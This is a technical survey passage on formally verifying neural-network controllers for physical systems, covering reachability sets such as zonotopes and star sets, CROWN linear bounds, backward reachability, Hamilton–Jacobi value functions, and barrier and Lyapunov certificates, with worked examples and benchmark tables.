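Everett measures the same effect on a double integrator (a mass whose acceleration is the action) with a controller of two layers of five neurons. One method uses the linear bounds described below to compute a range of actions, then applies the extremes of that range to every state. After a few steps, its box has about 650,000 times the area of the smallest box around the sampled states. A second method, Reach-LP, also uses linear bounds on the controller but substitutes them into the equations of motion before finding the extreme next states. Its box is still much too large, with about 1,600 times the area of the smallest box, but it is about 400 times smaller than the first method's. Reach-LP also took no longer to compute,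 at 0.017 seconds against 0.023 for the first method.

### Sets that can turn and bend

Boxes also lose the relations among the state variables. Suppose the system rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. At the next step, the tool rotates that whole box and draws another box around it. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs in any system that rotates or oscillates.

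A zonotope avoids it. It is a set of the form

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. To apply a linear map, the tool applies it to c and to each generator, and the result is exact, rotations included.

The factors βᵢ can also record how the action depends on the state. In the small loop, the initial states are 1.5 + 0.5β and the actions are −0.75 − 0.25β, with the same β. Their sum is therefore 0.75 + 0.25β, which ranges over [0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic in effect gives the action a separate factor β', so the sum becomes 0.75 + 0.5β − 0.25β', which ranges over the wider interval [0, 1.5].

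Zonotopes are convex, but nonlinear physics can turn a convex set into a nonconvex one. Polynomial zonotopes can represent some nonconvex sets because they also allow powers and products of the factors. For example, the points (β, β²) form an arc of a parabola, which no zonotope can represent. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that polynomial maps turn polynomial zonotopes into polynomial zonotopes, so polynomial physics in discrete time needs no approximation. A sigmoid (the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), common in older controllers) does need approximation, because no polynomial zonotope equals its graph.

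Each approximation error adds generators, which would soon become too numerous to handle. Tools therefore occasionally replace the least important generators with a box, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect.

A star set generalises the zonotope by letting the factors range over any region defined by linear inequalities, instead of only a cube. This suits ReLU units, because the tool can split the set where a neuron's input is zero by adding one inequality to each piece. The neuron passes its input through on one side and outputs zero on the other, so both pieces are exact. The number of pieces can double with every neuron whose input could be positive or negative. Tran and Xiang report successful proofs for emergency braking and cruise control with controllers of 50 to 200 neurons.

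### Enclosing the controller as a function

The other remedy is to replace the network with a simpler function plus an error bound that holds on the current set of states. The simpler function still depends on the state x, so the proof keeps the relation between state and action.

The cheapest choice is a pair of linear functions, one below the network and one above. CROWN, a method from research on image classifiers, computes them. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

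αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

CROWN writes the network's output in terms of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two bounding lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. It then repeats this for each earlier layer until the bound depends only on the input.

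The small loop shows the method at work if it starts from [−1, 2], where both neurons have an uncertain sign. The first reads x and the second −x, so

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 and −βx ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ (2 − x)/3.

The weights are −0.5 and 0.5. An upper bound on π(x) is therefore −0.5αx + (2 − x)/6, and a lower bound is −(x + 1)/3 − 0.5βx. With α = β = 1, adding x gives

(x − 2)/6 ≤ x' ≤ (x + 1)/3.

Over [−1, 2] the next state thus lies in [−0.5, 1], which is the exact range. Setting α = β = 0 gives [−1, 2], and plain intervals give [−2, 2.5]. All three bounds are sound. Since any slope between 0 and 1 is allowed, newer versions of CROWN search for the best slopes by gradient descent.

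A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval. It can follow curvature that a pair of lines would have to count as error, but it takes more computation, and an ordinary Taylor expansion does not work across the kink of a ReLU. Bernstein polynomials work with practically any activation function, including ReLU, because they require only the network's values on a regular grid and a limit on how steeply its output can change. But the grid for degree N has (N + 1)ⁿ points for n inputs, which rules out networks with many inputs.

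### How the tools combine these choices

Four early tools, all from 2019 or shortly after, together covered most of the approaches. According to Tran and Xiang, Verisig converts a network with sigmoid or tanh units into a hybrid system, a model that switches between sets of differential equations. This is possible because the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. Flow\*, an existing tool that tracks physics with Taylor models, can then analyse the controller and physics together. Verisig could not handle ReLU networks.

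Sherlock fitted a polynomial to the controller on the current set of states, bounded the error, and passed the result to Flow\* as a local Taylor model. ReachNN used Bernstein polynomials, which made it more general but slower. NNV propagated star sets through the controller's layers.

| Tool | Controller | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | differential equations | Taylor models |
| Sherlock's method | fitted polynomial with error bound | Taylor models |
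| ReachNN | Bernstein polynomial with error bound | Taylor models |
| NNV | star sets | star sets or zonotopes |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models |
| immrax | linear bounds | intervals |

CORA uses one kind of set throughout, so dependencies pass from the network to the physics without conversion. CROWN-Reach uses the fastest available technique for the network and a precise one for the physics, but it has to convert between their sets at every control update. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the basic trade-off in the field is that analyzing the network and the physics separately works for larger networks, while analyzing them jointly gives tighter sets.

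### Splitting the initial set

All these enclosures get tighter on smaller sets, so a tool can also cut I into pieces and analyse each one separately. Everett reports that cutting the double integrator's initial set into 16 pieces reduced Reach-LP's excess area from 1,590 to 34, and that the computation took 0.263 seconds. A more precise method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation, took 42.6 seconds without splitting and still had an excess area of 207.

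The amount of computation grows with the number of state variables that are initially uncertain, because halving n intervals gives 2ⁿ pieces. That is 4 pieces for the double integrator and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve uncertain variables. Cutting each of the quadrotor's intervals into ten would give a trillion. The cruise control benchmark has six state variables, but both accelerations start at exactly zero, so halving the other four intervals gives 16 pieces instead of 64.

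Tools therefore try to split some pieces more than others. One strategy in Everett's tutorial first simulates some samples. It then repeatedly splits the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the range of those samples, and does not split any piece whose set lies within that range.

Splitting the initial set is a bad substitute for keeping dependencies, even in one dimension. With the linear relation, a single piece is enough to prove the claim about the small loop. Plain intervals need 58 equal pieces for 10 steps and 3,326 for 20, since the error in each piece still grows by half at every step.

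### Branch-and-bound on the whole loop

Akinwande and colleagues' CLIPPER algorithm combines linear bounds with selective splitting and applies them to the physics as well as the network. It unrolls the control loop into one large graph, with a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each time step.

CLIPPER bounds a nonlinear term in the equations, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, by starting from upper and lower bounds that are linear between the points of a grid. It chooses a slope a and lowers the plane a·x until it lies below the lower bound at every grid point. It finds an upper plane the same way, by raising a plane above the upper bound. Any slope gives a valid plane, so the algorithm can optimise the slope just as CROWN does for a ReLU. The equations of motion can then be treated as more layers of a network, so standard bound propagation can run through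 the whole graph on a graphics processor.

The algorithm first computes a box for every time step, which is quick but discards dependencies. If a box fails the check, the algorithm traces linear bounds from that step all the way back to the initial state. If this fails too, it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of a state variable at any time step or by fixing a neuron as active or inactive. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate which split will improve the bound most. Splitting at a later step is often better than splitting the initial set. With 96 pieces each way, it made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller on the two benchmarks tested.

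The experiments used twelve problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time. The table gives each tool's proof time in seconds for the six claims that at least one tool proved. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are mixed-integer solvers of the kind described in the previous section.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
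| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | no proof | 12.0 | 111 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no proof | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no proof | no proof | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | no proof | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 865 | 265 | no proof | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | no proof | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |

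Akinwande and colleagues count ten problems as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA. Those totals include problems whose specification is false, where "solved" means only that the tool finished computing its sets. Counting only proofs, CLIPPER has six and CORA has five. CLIPPER is between 24 and about 1,400 times faster than the mixed-integer solvers, but its lead over CORA is much smaller. CORA is faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the vehicle turns and wrapping makes CLIPPER's boxes looser. No tool proved anything about the quadrotor or a spacecraft docking problem.

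CLIPPER could split neurons but never did. Only 7 of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller had an uncertain sign in the first pass, and most of the looseness came from the physics. The difficulty of these benchmarks therefore lies mainly outside the network, although a larger controller could change that. Training also affected proof time. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained to resist small changes in its input. CLIPPER verified that one in an eighth of the time it took for the other, and CORA in less than a thirtieth.

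The conversion to discrete time can change whether a claim is true, because it uses Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant throughout each step. Three competition tools proved the pendulum claim for continuous physics, but sampling finds violations of it in the Euler version.

The cart result is stranger, because five tools report a proof even though the cart, as the paper describes it, must leave the permitted position range of −2 to 2. The paper gives a step of one second, so an Euler step takes position p and velocity v to p + v and v − p + d, where d is the push from the rotating weight and never exceeds 0.1 in size. After three steps the position is within 0.3 of 2v − 2p. Since p is initially at least 0.6 and v at most −0.6, that position is −2.1 or less, whatever the controller does. Presumably the experiments used a finer step than the paper states, since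 five different programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

### One polynomial for a wide set

Xie and Alanwar keep the algorithm but change the polynomials it uses. Most tools that use Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes replace a nonlinear function with its Taylor expansion at the middle of the current range. This expansion is very accurate near its centre but can diverge farther out, at a distance that depends on where the function has singularities in the complex plane.

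The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for real x, but its denominator is zero at x = iπ, so its Taylor series at 0 converges only for |x| < π. Beyond that, adding terms makes the approximation worse. For a steeper sigmoid, with x/τ in place of x for some τ below 1, the series converges only for |x| < πτ. The limit is tightest when the input range is centred on the point where the sigmoid switches, which is often where the controller's decision changes.

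Chebyshev interpolation fits the polynomial at points spread over the whole range. For a range of half-width w and a singularity at height d above its middle, the error shrinks roughly like ρ⁻ᴺ as the degree N grows, where

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This is greater than 1 for every w, so the approximation converges on any range, though a wider range needs a higher degree. The table shows the largest error for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], which is slightly wider than the range where the Taylor series converges.

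| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

The gain in a closed loop is much smaller than these figures. At degree 4, the largest initial set for which the Chebyshev version could compute reachable states up to the time horizon was 1.05 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version's, for systems with sigmoids, tanh units, fractions or sines. The two versions gave identical results for systems with polynomial physics, as expected in theory. Xie and Alanwar attribute the modest ratios to the boxes that their method uses to store errors between steps. Wrapping enlarges these boxes whichever type of polynomial the tool uses.

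A small difference between the two versions can still decide whether a proof succeeds. On two test systems with suitably chosen initial sets, the Taylor sets blew up after 17 and 21 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved the specification for all 100. On the published benchmarks tested, with their published initial sets, both versions proved every specification and their sets agreed to eight digits. The versions differed on these benchmarks only when the initial sets were enlarged. For the cart with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version worked up to 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times.

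Splitting the initial set would often do as well. On one system, just below the Chebyshev limit, Taylor needed two pieces where Chebyshev needed one. On still wider sets it needed three against two, then four against three. The paper also reports that its first experiments gave ratios of 1.33 to 1.38, compared with 1.09 to 1.22 in the final ones, because the error bounds in the original Taylor baseline were 9 to 30 times too large. The Chebyshev method looks like an easy and sensible upgrade for controllers with steep sigmoids and wide initial sets, but it did slightly worse than Taylor on ReLU networks.

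### How far ahead the sets stay useful

A forward proof can cover a long horizon if the controller pulls trajectories together faster than approximation errors enlarge the computed sets. This happens when the initial set is below some critical size, and the horizon then hardly matters. In Xie and Alanwar's cart experiments with the sigmoid controller, an initial set 52 times the published width lasted 32 control updates with Taylor polynomials and 40 with Chebyshev. At 40 times the published width, every polynomial version lasted more than 640 updates.

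640 updates are still a finite horizon, but a forward calculation sometimes finds an invariant, a set that the loop's state never leaves once inside. If a computed set lies inside the set it was computed from, the earlier set is an invariant and the proof holds for all time. In the small loop, [1, 2] leads to [0.5, 1], which is not inside [1, 2], but the larger set [0, 2] leads to [0, 1], which is inside [0, 2]. This one step proves "always x ≥ −0.5" without a time limit for every initial state in [0, 2], which includes every state in I.

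## Proofs that work backward from the unsafe or target states

To prove safety, the tool starts from the bad set and computes its backward reachable sets, which contain the states from which the loop enters the bad set after one step, two steps and so on. If neither the bad set nor any of these sets contains a state in the initial set I, the loop is safe up to the horizon. To prove a reach specification, the tool starts from the target and looks for the states from which the loop is sure to reach it. The proof succeeds if these states include all of I.

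The small loop halves the state at every step, so each step backward doubles it. The bad set is x < −0.5. The states that are in it after one step are those below −1, after two steps those below −2, and after k steps those below −0.5·2ᵏ. None of these sets meets I = [1, 2], so the claim holds. One backward step is enough to prove it without a time limit, because every state below −1 is already in the bad set, so no state outside the bad set can enter it.

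### Which way the approximation may err

With a disturbance, one state can have several successors, so a set has two backward sets. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, call them the may-set, which contains the states from which the loop can land in the set on the next step, and the must-set, which contains the states from which it always does. Suppose the small loop's next state is 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [0, 0.3]. The target's may-set is then [−0.2, 0.8], and its must-set is [0.2, 0.4]. Avoiding the bad set depends on its may-set, because one possible disturbance is enough for a violation, while reaching the target depends on the target's must-set.

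Tools can seldom compute either set exactly. For avoidance they need an over-approximation of the may-set, which can cause a false alarm but cannot miss a dangerous starting state. For reaching they need an under-approximation of the must-set. Without the disturbance, the loop is in the target [0, 0.3] after two steps exactly when it starts in [0, 1.2]. An over-approximation such as [0, 2.5] would seem to prove that the loop is in the target at step 2 from every state in I, which is false for every start above 1.2. An under-approximation such as [0, 1.1] would only fail to prove that the loop is in the target at step 2 from the states between 1.1 and 1.2.

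### Why a network is hard to run backward

A ReLU returns 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 does not determine the input. In a whole network, the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs can form many separate regions, up to one for each activation pattern. The feedback loop also makes the computation circular, because bounds on the controller are tight only over a small region of states, and the tool needs them over the backward set, which it has not computed yet.

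*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) avoids this problem by first ignoring the network and using only the limits on its actions. Suppose the small loop's actions lie between −2 and 2 and its state stays in [−4, 4]. Then a state can enter the bad set in one step only if it is below 1.5. The set of states below 1.5 is far too large and overlaps I, but ordinary forward techniques can bound the network over it.

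*DRIP* (2022) repeats the calculation, each time using the latest backward set as the region. It uses CROWN's linear bounds, but plain intervals are enough for the small loop, even though they failed at the second step of the forward computation. Over [−4, 1.5] the action is at least −0.75, so only states below 0.25 can enter the bad set, and this already excludes I. Over [−4, 0.25] the action is at least −0.125, and the limit falls to −0.375. In the next round it falls to −0.6875. The whole backward set is then inside the bad set, which completes the proof for all time, provided the state stays in [−4, 4]. Further rounds approach the exact limit of −1.

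### Guessing a set, then checking it forward

DRIP handles only linear dynamics. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues extend it to nonlinear dynamics with DRiPy, which uses a mixed-integer program whose constraints relate the current state to the next one. The solver can constrain either state, so DRiPy requires the next state to lie in the unsafe set and computes the smallest and largest possible values of each current state variable. These bounds form a box, which becomes the new region. The algorithm repeats until a round shrinks the box by less than about 1% or ten rounds have passed.

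The tool represents the nonlinear terms in the program with polyhedral enclosures. Like CLIPPER, it starts from lower and upper bounds at grid points. It divides the grid into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and joins the bounds at each simplex's corners into a solid with flat faces. These solids contain the graph of the nonlinear function, and linear constraints with some binary variables can describe them exactly.

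Under-approximations need a different approach, because relaxing a constraint can only enlarge a set. The paper's three algorithms, SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN, each propose a box inside the over-approximation and run a forward analysis from it. If the forward set lies inside the target, the box is a valid under-approximation. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot make the result unsound. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre. CRISP samples points, keeps those whose forward sets land in the target, and fits the largest box inside their convex hull. CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the failed samples, which suits backward sets with holes.

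The tests go back five steps on three systems from the annual competition, with newly trained controllers. In the attitude control problem, which has six state variables, the older method HyBReach-MILP took 1,872 seconds for the smallest controller and returned a box that fills 63% of the domain, the region of states under consideration. DRiPy without refinement took 78 seconds and returned a box that fills 4% of the domain. With refinement, it took 1,166 seconds and the box fills 0.02%. Part of this gap arises because HyBReach-MILP often hit the limit of 900 seconds per solver call, which left its boxes looser than they might have been.

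CRISP found a certified under-approximation in all nine cases, whereas an earlier tool, BURNS, found one only for the cart with the rotating weight. BURNS did better there, with boxes up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's. For attitude control, CRISP took about an hour and a half, and its box had less than a thousandth of the target's volume.

### Meeting in the middle

Backward steps take a lot of computation, so FABRIC uses few of them. It computes forward sets from I for most of the horizon and backward sets for the last few steps. To prove a reach claim, it checks that the final forward set lies inside the under-approximated must-set. To prove avoidance, it checks that every forward set is disjoint from the bad set and that the final one is also disjoint from all the backward sets.

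The table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers. The forward-only method checks both claims in a single run.

| System | Forward and backward steps | Forward only, both claims | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

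FABRIC is thus clearly better on one of the three systems. The totals probably overstate its running time a little, since both claims need the same forward steps and a tool could compute them once. But the forward-only method is OvertPoly, one of the slower tools in the previous section's comparison, so it is still unknown whether backward steps would also help a fast forward tool.

The paper describes two of its benchmarks oddly. The cart's target begins at position 0.5, but under the printed equations the cart is below −0.7 after 20 steps, whatever the controller does. It doesn't pass through the target earlier either, so the cart's reach time cannot be the time of a successful proof unless the paper misprints the problem. The unicycle's domain limits its speed to between −1 and 1, although it starts at 1.5. That may be a misprint too, but the domain matters in backward analysis because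 the solver does not search for dangerous states outside it.

### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope extends the zonotopes of the previous section with factors that can only be −1 or 1. The other factors can still take any value from −1 to 1, and linear equations may relate the factors to each other. With n two-valued factors, a hybrid zonotope can describe up to 2ⁿ separate pieces. The graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments, so a hybrid zonotope with one two-valued factor can describe it exactly.

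Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, show that the set of all input-output pairs of a ReLU network is a hybrid zonotope. To work backward, their method keeps the pairs whose output lies in the target and takes their inputs. A companion paper by the same group covers nonlinear dynamics and other activation functions, for which the sets are over-approximations.

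*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the method to controllers with memory. A recurrent network's output depends on hidden values from earlier steps, so two trajectories can pass through the same state and then diverge. The algorithm therefore builds the set of pairs (initial state, state at step t) for the whole closed loop. Restricting the initial state gives the forward set, and restricting the state at step t gives the backward set.

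Every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative adds a binary factor, and these factors accumulate over time. The user can cap their number. The algorithm then ranks all such ReLUs by −αβ/2, where [α, β] is the range of the neuron's input. This is the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU's graph over that range, and it measures how much precision the triangle approximation would lose. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked ReLUs exact and replaces the others with their triangles.

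The example is small, with two carts joined by springs, four state variables, a controller with eight memory units, and five time steps. Nine ReLUs were still uncertain at the end, few enough for an exact answer. The backward set of a chosen unsafe box intersected I, so the method described every unsafe initial state and the path from it, not just a single counterexample. However, a second recurrent network with four units replaces the carts' physics, and the analysis does not include that network's error. Zhang and Xu consider forward analysis generally preferable for safety checks, because I is usually much smaller than the domain that a backward computation has to cover.

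### Asking whether any controller could succeed

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, usually does not fix the controller in advance. It treats safety as a game in which the controller picks actions u to keep the state out of the bad set, while the disturbance d is chosen to drive it in. Let g be a function that is positive outside the bad set and zero or negative inside it. The value V(t, x) is the lowest g reached during the next t seconds if the state starts at x and both sides play optimally. If V is positive, some controller can keep the system safe for that long against any disturbance; otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure.

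Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write the equation for V as

max{ ∂V/∂t − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x),

where H(x, p) is the maximum over u of the minimum over d of p·f(x, u, d). With p = ∇V, the product p·f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. If the worst moment is now, V equals g. If it lies ahead, good play by both sides keeps the value constant as time passes, so ∂V/∂t equals H.

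For a boat at distance x from some rocks, g(x) = x. Its motor can push it away at up to 1 unit per second, and the current can push it towards the rocks at up to 1.5. When both push as hard as they can, the boat drifts towards the rocks at 0.5 units per second, so V = x − 0.5t with t seconds to go. Both ∂V/∂t and H are then −0.5, as the equation requires. With 4 seconds to go, the current can push any boat within 2 units of the rocks onto them, whatever the motor does.

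This is a different question from whether a given network π is safe, as one step of the small loop shows. With actions between −2 and 2:

- from x < 1.5, some action leads to the bad set;
- from x < −1, the network's action leads there;
- from x < −2.5, every action leads there.

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis of a safety claim computes the set of states from which no controller can guarantee safety. If this set overlaps the initial set I, no controller can satisfy the claim, so the network π fails. If the set does not overlap I, a safe controller exists, but π may not be one. To analyse π itself, one can replace the control input u with π(x) in the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which leaves only the minimum over the disturbance d. Engineers also use the value function V as a safety filter, which lets π act while V is positive and otherwise overrides it with the optimal action from the Hamilton–Jacobi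 solution. A proof then covers the network and filter together.

The standard method solves the equation on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a pursuit between two aircraft, Givens and colleagues use 81 points along each of three dimensions, for a total of 531,441. At 81 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid needs about 280 billion points, and a grid for their thirteen-dimensional quadrotor model needs about 6 × 10²⁴.

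### Learned value functions and their errors

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes t and x and returns an estimate of V. Training picks random points and reduces the residual, the amount by which the left side of the equation differs from zero.

Reinforcement-learning versions work in discrete time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation as V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}. Any sufficiently negative constant also solves this equation, so training usually adds a discount factor γ, which makes the solution unique but changes it. A common form is V = (1 − γ)g + γ·min{g, max V}. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state with g = 1 leads unavoidably to one where g stays at −0.1. The discounted value of the first state is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, which is positive even though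 failure is certain.

These methods scale to far more dimensions than grid-based methods. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. But accuracy on benchmarks does not bound the error at every state, and a network that slightly overestimates V near the boundary classifies unsafe states as safe.

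Givens and colleagues measured how often this happens in the aircraft pursuit, whose true solution is known. In a six-dimensional version, DeepReach misclassified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe. Their method, ConDR, reduced this to 0.06% by training the network to underestimate the value function rather than overestimate it. They then used the learned functions as safety filters, starting the aircraft only from states that are safe under the true solution. Against a learned adversary, 9.8% of the runs with DeepReach's filter ended in a collision, compared with 7.8% with ConDR's. A correct value function and an ideal filter would have prevented all of these collisions.

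A bound on the residual can correct for such errors. If V ≤ g and ∂V/∂t − H ≤ ε everywhere, the learned value is at most εT too high, where T is the horizon. Every truly unsafe state then has a learned value of at most εT, so moving the threshold from zero to εT gives a sound over-approximation of the unsafe set. It is difficult to establish the residual bound over the whole domain. Givens and colleagues sample 200,000 random points, from which they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the residual is below a certain bound on 99% of the domain, but a trajectory that crosses the other 1% can pick up a larger error. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) likewise corrects DeepReach's unsafe set with an error bound, which is also probabilistic for general nonlinear systems.

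Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, replace the samples with a proof. They use dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear functions over continuous regions, to search for a point where the residual exceeds ε₂. If dReal finds one, they train the network further around that point and search again. Once no such point exists and the error at the final time T is below ε₁, the learned value at time t is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true one. This bound gives both an over- and an under-approximation of the unsafe set. The paper's worked example is the double integrator, whose two state variables are few enough for an ordinary grid. ConDR has only the sampled bound for the thirteen-dimensional quadrotor.

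## Proofs by a certificate function

Most forward and backward computations follow the loop step by step, so they stop at a finite horizon. The inequalities on a certificate function involve only a state and the next one. If they hold throughout a region that the loop never leaves, they hold at every step of every trajectory that starts there, so the tool doesn't have to compute trajectories.

### Barrier functions

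A barrier function B proves safety. With x' for the next state, as before, its conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial-state set I;
- B(x) > 0 for every x in the bad set;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0.

Every trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 by the first condition and keeps B ≤ 0 by the third. The second condition means that no state with B ≤ 0 is bad, so no trajectory enters the bad set.

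In the small loop, B(x) = x² − 2x = x(x − 2) is a barrier function. It is at most 0 exactly on [0, 2], which contains I = [1, 2]. When x is below −0.5, both factors are negative, so B is positive. The third condition also holds because the loop never leaves [0, 2], the invariant that ended the forward computation. For any barrier function, the states with B ≤ 0 form such an invariant.

B may rise along a trajectory as long as it stays at most 0. For example, when the state goes from 1 to 0.5, B rises from −1 to −0.75. In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition limits the rate of change instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a function h with the opposite sign, so that h ≥ 0 marks the safe side. It requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh wherever h ≥ 0, for some positive α. This lets h fall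 as the state moves towards the edge of the safe region, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks to zero at the edge.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that the loop settles at a rest point x\*. Let S be a closed and bounded set that contains x\* and that the loop never leaves. V must be continuous on S and satisfy:

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S;
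- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so V tends to 0. Since V is zero only at x\*, the state approaches x\*.

For the small loop, V(x) = x² works. The next value of V is 0.25x², so V falls by 0.75x² at each step and κ = 0.75. V is at most 4 on I, so after five steps it is at most 4/4⁵ = 1/256, which puts the state within 1/16 of zero. This proves that "eventually x ≤ 0.1" holds, and that x reaches this range within five steps. The flawed lasso test would have wrongly refuted the claim.

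The same V cannot prove safety, because the smallest region of the form V ≤ c that contains I is [−2, 2], which includes bad states. Getting both guarantees usually requires two functions, or one that meets both sets of conditions.

A disturbance w weakens the second condition to V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds some ν. Li and colleagues show that the state cannot leave the region V ≤ ρ if ν ≤ κρ, because the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. For example, the small loop with a disturbance could be x' = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. If V(x) = x², the condition holds with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w², since (0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w². This gives ν = 0.02 and ρ = ν/κ = 0.04, so the region is [−0.2, 0.2]. The state can leave any smaller interval [−r, r], because it can move from r to 0.5r + 0.1, which is greater than r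 when r < 0.2.

A third kind of certificate, the contraction metric, measures the distance between two trajectories instead of the distance to a rest point. If that distance shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, all trajectories converge to one another. Engineers use contraction metrics for controllers that follow a changing path. The verifier has to check pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables.

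### The learner and the verifier

Control engineers traditionally construct certificates by hand, often from the energy of the physical system. A neural controller rarely offers such a formula, so researchers train a second network to serve as B or V. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the usual cycle, which Solanki and colleagues also use for value functions:

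1. Sample states and their successors, and train the certificate network on them. The training loss is the amount by which the network violates the conditions at the samples.
2. Pass the trained network to a verifier, which looks for a violation anywhere in the region.
3. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop. Otherwise add the violating state to the samples and return to step 1.

This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, and comes from research on generating programs automatically. In the small loop, a learner given no bad states might propose B(x) = x − 2. This function is at most 0 on I and remains so as the loop runs, but it is also negative at the bad state −1. The verifier returns −1 as a counterexample, and the learner must find a function that is positive there, such as x² − 2x.

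The cycle is not guaranteed to end. The claim may be false, or the certificate network may be too small to represent any valid certificate. In either case, the failure does not show that the controller is unsafe.

FOSSIL, a tool from Abate's group at Oxford, can train the controller and the certificate together. This makes a proof more likely to succeed, because the learner can adjust the controller as well as the certificate. The proof then covers only the adjusted controller, so this approach doesn't help someone who has to certify a network without changing it.

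The verifier in step 2 is traditionally an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas has a solution. SMT solvers can handle general formulas but perform poorly on networks. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer tried five SMT solvers and the algebra program Mathematica on a safety condition for a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had no answer after 12 hours, Z3 and a variant of it returned "unknown", and Mathematica ran out of memory. According to the same paper, related work on guarantees that hold for unlimited time had not handled more than 30 neurons in similar settings. Manganaris and colleagues write in their survey that certificates scale well, but this holds more clearly for learning them than for checking them.

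### Checking the inequalities with bound propagation

α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN's linear bounds, is the main alternative to SMT solvers. It treats the controller, the environment model and the certificate as one large function and looks for a lower bound above zero. The tool first searches for counterexamples by gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it turns to bound propagation with branch-and-bound, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

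The tool accepts only boxes as regions, but the state of a stable loop can leave a box. Suppose the loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at every step. The corner (1, 1) of the square from −1 to 1 then moves to (0, 1.27), outside the square. The loop maps the disc of radius 1 into itself, and V(x) = x₁² + x₂² falls at every step.

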